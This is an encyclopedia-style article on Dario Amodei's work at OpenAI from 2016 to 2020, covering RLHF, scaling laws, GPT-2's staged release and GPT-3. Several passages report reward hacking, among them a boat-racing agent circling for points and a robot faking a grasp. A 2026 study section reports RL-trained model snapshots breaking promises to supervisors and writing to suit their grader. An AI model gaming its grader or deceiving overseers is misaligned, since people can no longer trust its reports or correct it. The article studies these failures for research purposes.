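# Dario Amodei at OpenAI, 2016–2020: human feedback, scaling, GPT-2 and GPT-3

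## Joining OpenAI and learning from human preferences, 2016–2017

Dario Amodei (born 1983) is an American artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, from mid-2016 to the end of 2020. He joined as a safety researcher and was vice president of research by the time he left. He co-wrote the 2017 paper behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's choices between samples of behaviour, and played a leading role in developing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

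OpenAI was about six months old when Amodei joined. Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues had announced it as a nonprofit company on 11 December 2015, in a statement reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). Its aim was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) put the backing at $1 billion, but the laboratory was small, with a full-time staff of 60 according to an early OpenAI mission page.

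Amodei studied physics at Stanford, earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton with a thesis on the collective behaviour of neural circuits, and then studied cancer cells at Stanford's medical school. He moved into machine learning in November 2014 at the Chinese search company Baidu, where he worked on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system for English and Mandarin. A year later he went to Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Brockman had tried and failed to recruit him for OpenAI's founding team in 2015, according to a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished in 2026. By mid-2016 Amodei had changed his mind because of the quality of OpenAI's researchers, and he was soon staying up late with Brockman to train agents on video games.

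### Basic concepts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts from random values, then repeatedly measures how wrong the network's output is (the loss) and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs) or, for large runs, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for 24 hours, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

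Reinforcement learning (RL) suits tasks with no right answer to copy. An agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number called the reward. The part of the agent that chooses actions is its policy, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. Somebody has to define that reward, and Amodei had been writing about how this goes wrong before he joined OpenAI.

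### The problem with written rewards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by poor design. It illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that route is quicker (a side effect), cover up a mess instead of removing it (reward hacking), or throw away somebody's phone because people have no time to check every item (scalable oversight). It might also experiment with a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift). Public discussion of AI accidents had mostly concerned superintelligent machines, which Amodei and colleagues thought invited needless speculation. They thought existing systems already gave researchers enough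 to work on.

Reward hacking is the problem most directly related to what Amodei did next. It can happen when a designer rewards a measure that normally tracks the desired result, and optimising hard for that measure breaks the connection. In an office, using more bleach normally means more cleaning, but a robot rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses can pour it down the drain. Amodei and his colleagues proposed ten partial remedies, including capping the reward and planting vulnerabilities as trip wires, but thought a full solution would be very difficult.

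Their discussion of oversight came closer to the later method. A person would judge a small share of the agent's behaviour, a model would learn to predict those judgements, and its predictions would supply the reward for the rest. As a simple example, they imagined an agent that learned to play Atari games by asking to see the reward only a handful of times. This part drew heavily on an informal essay that one of the six authors had already posted online.

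In December 2016, Jack Clark and Amodei described a real case of reward hacking in an OpenAI post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, in Universe, its software for testing agents on games. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The team had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle, timing each pass to hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling.

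### How the 2017 method works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system along these lines. It was joint work between OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The obvious design, in which a person scores everything the agent does, is too expensive, because RL agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the team trained a second network, the reward model, to stand in for the person. (They called it a reward predictor.) The whole process is a loop:

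1. The policy acts in the environment. The reward model scores each step, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted total.
2. The system cuts the resulting behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and sends pairs of them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The system discards pairs of this last kind.
4. The reward model trains on all the choices so far, so that its scores predict them better.
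5. To choose new questions, the system keeps several reward models (usually three), each with its own random resample of the choices. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and shows the person those on which the models disagree most.

These stages run at the same time, so the person keeps judging fresh behaviour as the policy improves.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians have used since the 1950s, the Bradley–Terry model. Let R_A be the sum of predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

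P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the predicted rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice: 0.31 if the person picks A, and 1.31 if the person picks B. A surprising choice therefore moves the parameters more. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

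They asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores. On some tasks, their method of choosing which pairs to ask about did worse than picking pairs at random.

### What the experiments found

Most experiments used tasks with a known reward, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only to grade it afterwards. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the on-screen score. The judges were mostly contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per pair, so a run needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

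On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human choices did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The team also tried artificial choices, in which a program always picked the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Human choices ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient, except with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. For Ant, the team had told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

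Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human choices each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary RL because an agent acting at random rarely overtakes a car, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents improved substantially but never matched training on the true score, even with artificial choices. In Q*bert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The DeepMind team's own summary, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), was blunter, saying that in games like Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all". Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, while results for the alternatives are averaged over three or five runs, so small differences mean little.

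The method was mainly intended for tasks that have no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips in less than an hour from about 900 choices. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and an agent in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these choices themselves, and the evidence is video because there was no true score to check against. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post by Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, reports that the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant than the one learned from human feedback.

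The post also describes a failure that matters more for safety. A robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The team fixed this by adding visual cues to make depth easier to judge. In Pong, when all the human choices came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies. Because the reward was learned from people, nobody had to write it down, but an agent could still exploit gaps in what the reward model had learned or in what people could see.

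### Language models, 2019–2020

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method from video clips to text. They used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters. Labelers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. The reward model learned from those picks, and RL then adjusted the language model to score well. The reward had a second term:

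R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the text that follows, and r is the reward model's score. ρ and π are the probabilities that the original and adjusted language models assign to y. If the adjusted model makes a text far more likely than the original did, the logarithm grows and the reward falls. β sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift into incoherent text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, for which high scores are meaningless.

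The method needed little data to adjust style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the adjusted model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. It worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but these figures overstated the summaries' quality. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and using the first three sentences of the text as the summary did better. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers checked for copying because it was quick, and that the model had learned to copy as a result.

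They also reported a bug. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to get the lowest possible ratings while still writing fluent English. Because the instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced only that. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice the problem until training had finished.

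Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tackled the labeling problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained their labelers closely and answered their questions in a chat room. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

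The result has two caveats. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries to imitate, so the comparison does not show how much of the result came from the method and how much from the money and care that went into the data. Also, when they optimized a model heavily against an earlier version of the reward model, its summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. This is the same problem as the 2016 bleach example, except that the reward was learned rather than written.

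### Whether Amodei co-invented RLHF

Biographies of Amodei call him a co-inventor of RLHF, and the author lists partly support this. Christiano's name comes first on the 2017 paper and Amodei's last, where machine learning papers often list a senior researcher. On the 2019 paper, Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon share first place, and Amodei is sixth of eight. On the 2020 paper he is eighth of nine, and a footnote names Christiano as team lead. None of the three papers says who had which idea. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's short official biography, *Dario Amodei*, says he led several OpenAI safety teams, whose work included human preferences. That fits a senior colleague better than a sole originator.

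The basic idea is also older than any of these papers. Brad Knox and Peter Stone had been learning reward functions from human feedback since 2009, and Riad Akrour and colleagues trained agents on human rankings from 2011. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as Akrour's, but claimed its scale as new. Akrour's tasks had four degrees of freedom or small sets of states, with hand-coded features, and people compared whole runs. The 2017 system handled dozens of degrees of freedom and raw Atari images. Because it used short clips, it collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. It is fair to call Amodei a "co-inventor" of the deep learning version later used for language models, as long as Christiano comes first, but too generous to credit him with the idea of learning a reward from people.

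### RLHF since 2020

OpenAI later used the method beyond summaries, including to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The method became a standard step in turning a language model into an assistant, and researchers have since simplified it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) kept the human comparisons used in 2017 but removed the RL step, adjusting the language model directly on the comparisons. In its experiments, this controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF did, and matched or beat RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

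RL has grown in importance, now often with automatic graders in place of human judges, and so has the old worry that training teaches models to please their grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether training does this. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one RL run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

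A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. More RL had made the model's honesty depend more on what the documents described the grader as rewarding. These versions had no safety training, so the numbers do not describe the public version of o3. The grader in the invented documents was automatic, so the result is about RL in general more than about human feedback. Højmark and colleagues point to similar signs in other models, including early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8, from Amodei's company, which speculated about what a grader would check and wrote to suit it.

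The boat in CoastRunners could collect points without any concept of a grader, and anyone watching the screen could see that something was wrong. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward is harder to catch. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, it behaves exactly like a model that shares their aims, so training does not correct it.

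## The Big Blob of Compute hypothesis and GPT-2, 2017–2019

While Amodei worked on human feedback, he also wrote an internal OpenAI memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that a few scalable ingredients, above all compute and data, matter far more for AI progress than clever methods. He discussed the argument again in February 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

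The memo does not appear to have been published, so outsiders know it mainly from Amodei's recollections. The journalist Kevin Roose described it in The Atlantic in September 2026 as 26 pages long and written in 2017, according to a Chinese summary of that article, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Amodei also dates the memo to 2017, but he told Patel that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, "had just come out" when he wrote it. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have been thinking of an early internal version, since he also remembers his colleague Alec Radford working on GPT-1 in 2017; otherwise, his recollection is off by about a year.

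### The seven ingredients

Amodei recalled listing seven things that matter:

- Compute. More arithmetic pays for a larger network, more training, or both.
- Quantity of data. A large network with too little data tends to memorise it.
- Quality and breadth of data. GPT-1 learned from fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not help much with other text. Amodei saw models begin to generalise only once OpenAI trained them on a wide range of web pages.
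- Training time. A network that stops training early falls short of what its size and data allow.
- An objective that can "scale to the moon". Whatever training rewards has to remain a useful target as the model improves. Amodei's examples were predicting the next word and reaching a goal in RL, whether the reward is objective (as in mathematics) or subjective (as in RLHF).
- Normalization and conditioning, which he counted as two items. Both keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range. A deep network passes numbers through many layers, and small imbalances can grow until training fails, however much compute is available.

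This list leaves more room for cleverness than the memo's title suggests, because someone has to find an objective that scales and a network that trains stably. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei accepted that older network designs would have improved at a different rate from the transformer, the design behind GPT models, because they are worse at using text from much earlier in the input.

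The list also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. When Patel asked what would explain a plateau, Amodei suggested a shortage of data or compute, the wrong architecture, or a loss function that gives too little weight to rare but essential tokens. Almost any failure would fit one of these explanations. The hypothesis is easier to refute, and more interesting, as a prediction that AI can keep improving without a fundamentally new method.

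### Where the idea came from

Amodei formed this view gradually between 2014 and 2017. At Baidu, he had plenty of data and chips to build the best speech recognition system he could. He tried simple changes, such as adding layers, training for longer and repeating the data fewer times, and saw consistent patterns in the results. Greg Diamos, a colleague there, told Big Technology in 2025 that this was the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. Other Baidu researchers observed such patterns too, and in 2017 a group led by Joel Hestness published a thorough study of how performance changes with model and dataset size.

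At first he thought it might apply only to speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI's founding, he met Ilya Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that researchers should give the models good data and enough room, and otherwise not interfere. He later saw the same patterns in the video game Dota and in robotics. Many people regarded robotics as a counterexample, but he thought it only lacked data. He told Patel that in 2019 he still gave only about even odds that scaling would lead to the very powerful AI he now expects.

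In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez estimated in May 2018 how much compute well-known AI systems had used in training. They made two estimates for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom. Multiplying the speed of its two chips by 5.5 days of training and an assumed 33% utilisation gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and counting the network's operations gave 0.0054. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years before 2012.

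These were prominent systems that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the largest training runs. The analysis also listed important results that had needed little compute, including the original transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. OpenAI built GPT-1 and its successors on the transformer, which fits poorly with the hypothesis that new methods matter relatively little.

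*Compute Trends*, which covered more systems and used data up to 2022, found slower growth than OpenAI had. It estimated a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year, and discussed the difference from OpenAI's figure. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar case in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay of March 2019. He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods that built in human knowledge of the problem eventually lost to search and learning, general methods that could use more compute. Amodei considers this basically the same hypothesis as his own.

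### Does it matter that people need less data?

Sutton, however, is sceptical of large language models, and in 2026 Patel put a version of his objection to Amodei. According to this objection, a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, plus specially built practice environments, to learn Excel, so if today's models do, researchers may be scaling the wrong thing.

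Amodei agreed it was a "genuine puzzle" that models train on trillions of tokens when no person encounters trillions of words, but he guessed that the difference probably doesn't matter. A language model starts from random numbers, while evolution has already given the human brain much of its structure, so he placed training somewhere between human evolution and human learning. Once trained, a model can adapt quickly to new material in a long prompt.

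Patel asked why, in that case, companies build RL environments to teach models particular software. Amodei said the aim was to get models to generalise. He remembered giving a model, around the time of GPT-2, a list of house sizes and prices, and watching it continue the pattern. It was doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem. He expects training on many RL tasks to produce the same kind of generalisation.

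This explains how a method that needs a lot of data could still succeed, but not why it would be the best one. If someone found a way to match these models with only as much data as a person learns from, it would be hard to argue that new methods matter little.

Amodei also claimed that RL now scales the way pre-training (the initial training on text) did. He said scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time brings a similar gain. For mathematics contests, he cited other companies' published results. For a wider range of tasks, he cited Anthropic's internal results but gave no figures. Patel noted that no scaling law for RL was publicly known.

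### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

GPT-1 convinced Amodei that language was a good place to apply the hypothesis. Radford and three colleagues, not including Amodei, trained a transformer with 117 million parameters to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it by training it a little further on labelled examples of each task. With these slight adjustments, the same general model did well on many different tests. Amodei took this to mean that a good language model was "halfway to everywhere".

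GPT-2 dropped the task-specific training. In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues reasoned in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that ordinary web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks, such as an English phrase followed by its French translation. A model has to learn something about translation to predict that text well. A system built for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A general system needs p(output | input, task), and the description of the task can be part of the text.

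The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. For training data, the team collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, a rough measure of other users' approval. This gave about 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. The design was close to GPT-1's, with some changes for numerical stability, such as moving normalization to the start of each block of the network and shrinking some of the initial weights in deeper networks. The model was still improving when they stopped training.

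Radford and colleagues measured its predictions partly by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average loss per word)

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception, the One Billion Word Benchmark, shuffles its sentences, so a model can't use earlier sentences as context. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 cut the record perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6. A perplexity of 10 means that the predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among ten words.

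Results on other tasks were much more uneven:

| Task | GPT-2 | Best existing systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (accuracy) | 70.7% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| Answering questions about a passage (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 55 | nearly 89 | 89 |
| Translating French into English without paired training data (BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations) | 11.5 | 33.5 | not given |
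| Answering factual questions from memory (exact matches) | 4.1% | 30–50%, with document search | not given |

GPT-2 was even weaker at summarizing. When the team prompted it by adding "TL;DR:" after a news article, its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. It also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. Radford and colleagues described its performance without task-specific training as "far from use-able" in practice. The results were important because performance improved with model size. The full model answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest one, and performance across tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Some test material had appeared in the training data, but the team found that this raised scores only slightly.

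Radford and Jeffrey Wu are joint first authors of the paper, followed by Rewon Child and David Luan. Amodei and Sutskever are listed last, marked as equal contributors. As with the papers on human feedback, the author list does not show who did what. Big Technology describes Amodei, by then a research director, as directly involved. To Vima lists jockeying over credit among the reasons he and his future Anthropic co-founders eventually left OpenAI.

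### The staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version, withholding the full model, the dataset and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cited possible misuse as the reason, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. GPT-2's samples could stay coherent for a page or more, although they sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar topics, about half the samples were reasonable.

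The full model followed in steps over nine months:

- In February, OpenAI released a model with 124 million parameters.
- In May, it released one with 355 million and a dataset of samples from all four sizes. It also began sharing the two larger models with selected partners.
- In August, it released one with 774 million, together with a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations.
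- On 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported, it released the full model with 1.5 billion.

(OpenAI had first given the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, which it later attributed to a counting error.)

OpenAI did not lay out these steps in its February announcement. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review described the change as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, nevertheless described February as the start of a staged process.

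OpenAI used the time between releases to gather evidence. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real New York Times article. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the generated stories credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. A person had picked the better samples, so the test was closer to a propagandist working with GPT-2 than to GPT-2 working alone. The groups were also fairly small, with 125 people for each version of the story in the first experiment, according to the methods appendix for *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020).

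Kreps and McCain then automated the selection and compared model sizes. Average credibility scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Readers often noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The small difference between the two largest models made OpenAI more willing to release the full version.

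Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than the reported accuracy figures suggest. A simple classifier was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model but only 74% accurate on text from the largest. A stronger detector reached about 95%. These tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts, which is unlikely on a real website. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds will catch 95 of them but also flag 495 human posts, so most of its flags will be wrong. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, along with other evidence such as account activity.

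OpenAI looked for signs of misuse on public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some discussion, mostly by people with little technical knowledge, but no strong evidence of actual misuse. Discussion had declined by mid-May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminal groups. The monitoring also took place before the full model was public, so it was weak evidence about what would happen after release.

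### Hype, openness and replication

Many researchers disliked the February decision. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping the model, spreading fear and getting in the way of reproducibility. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

GPT-2's poor scores on practical tasks give some support to the charge of hype. But a model doesn't need to summarise accurately to produce spam, and the Cornell surveys later showed that GPT-2's news stories could be convincing. OpenAI had also been open about its doubts, writing in the announcement that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

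The critics had a stronger case on openness, because outsiders could not check the original model or study its training data. GROVER's developers, whose similar model generated fake news, argued that withholding models could also weaken defences. Their largest model detected text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy, and they thought a generator was the best tool for recognising its own output. Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI replied that release also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. OpenAI's best detector was based on RoBERTa, a different kind of network, and outperformed GPT-2-based detectors of the same size. It still needed samples of GPT-2's output for training, but OpenAI had published those in May.

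Withholding GPT-2 could only delay others from building similar models. OpenAI had said in February that some researchers would be able to reproduce the model, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Nvidia had meanwhile trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy. OpenAI finished the planned releases anyway, to give other developers a complete example of the process.

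OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 influenced other laboratories. GROVER's developers released their models in stages, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. This suggests that OpenAI had started the discussion it wanted about publication, whether or not the delay prevented any harm.

### Amodei's part in the decision

Amodei publicly supported withholding the full model by signing the February announcement, along with his sister Daniela Amodei, Radford, Wu, Sutskever, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. He did not sign the May update that introduced staged release or co-author the report by Solaiman and colleagues. None of these documents identifies who made the final decision. Big Technology reports that some colleagues thought Amodei too focused on secrecy, and that the timing of model releases was outside his control.

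In November 2026, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. OpenAI could not wait for such filters with GPT-2 in 2019, because anyone who downloaded the model could run it without OpenAI's oversight.

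## Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2019–2020

GPT-2's results had improved with size, but four models were too few to show how much improvement a given increase would bring. In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gave formulas for calculating this. Amodei was one of the ten authors. The formulas quantified part of his Big Blob of Compute hypothesis, and OpenAI used them to plan GPT-3, the much larger model it described that May.

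### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

The team trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, collected in much the same way as GPT-2's. They then measured each model's loss on text that they had kept out of training. The loss fell along smooth curves called power laws, as long as the model had enough of everything else:

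L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute, in petaflop/s-days, used to train a model of the best size for that amount of compute. The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens. The exponents matter more, because they determine how fast the loss falls as N, D or C grows. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of 16%. Ten times the data cuts it by 20%, and ten times the compute by 11%.

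For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of 2.30, or a perplexity of 10 per token. With 15 billion parameters, the loss is 1.93 and the perplexity 6.9. Progress is predictable, but according to the third formula, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

The network's shape mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Design mattered more, since LSTMs, an older kind of network, predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later words. These results support Amodei's emphasis on scale within one good design, but they are much weaker evidence on whether new designs matter.

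Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the curves took this form. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks.

### The case for larger models

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training data. The trade-off follows from a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token.

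Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.73, while the amount of training data grew as only C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 5.4 times larger and trained on about 1.9 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Large models learned more from each token, so it was better to train a big model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. The team estimated that this would reach a given loss with 65% less compute than the usual practice of training a smaller model until its loss nearly stopped falling.

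They also calculated where their formulas must fail. If data grows as slowly as they advised, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. The two cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, although the team thought these numbers could be off by a factor of ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute.

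### How OpenAI built GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate above gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOPs. That is 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2.

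GPT-3's design was almost the same as GPT-2's, except that some layers used less computation to connect distant words. The training data changed more. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team cut from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by removing duplicates and favouring pages that resembled better sources. They added English Wikipedia, two collections of books and an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset, and trained the model on some of these smaller sources two or three times.

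Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and their formulas helped the GPT-3 team choose the model's size and training data. Brown and colleagues so trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. For GPT-3's compute, the 2020 formula recommends a model roughly two to three times larger than GPT-3. The loss deviated only slightly from the predicted curve over another hundredfold increase in compute.

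### Few-shot learning

Before GPT-3, the usual way to make a language model do a task well was to fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples. In few-shot learning, the user instead puts a few examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Its parameters do not change. A short prompt for one of the team's tests, in which the model has to restore words whose letters have been rotated, might look like this:

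```
lyinevitab = inevitably
ketmar = market
dengar = garden
terwin =
```

A model that has picked up the pattern should continue with "winter". With an instruction but no examples, GPT-3 got 3.7% of such words right. One example raised this to 21.7%, and 100 examples to 37.9%. Examples usually helped larger models more.

It is unclear how much of this counts as learning. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, so examples of translation in the prompt probably cue a skill it already has. The rotated words are better evidence of learning from the prompt, because such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web. Brown and colleagues thought the answer might vary by task.

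### What GPT-3 could and could not do

The best existing systems in this table were mostly fine-tuned for the task, while GPT-3 saw only examples in its prompt.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best existing system |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: predicting the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA: answering trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0%, with document search |
| Natural Questions: answering factual questions | 29.9% | 44.5%, with document search |
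| CoQA: answering questions about a passage (F1) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE: a mixed set of language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| RACE-h: high school reading comprehension | 46.8% | 90.0% |
| WiC: whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

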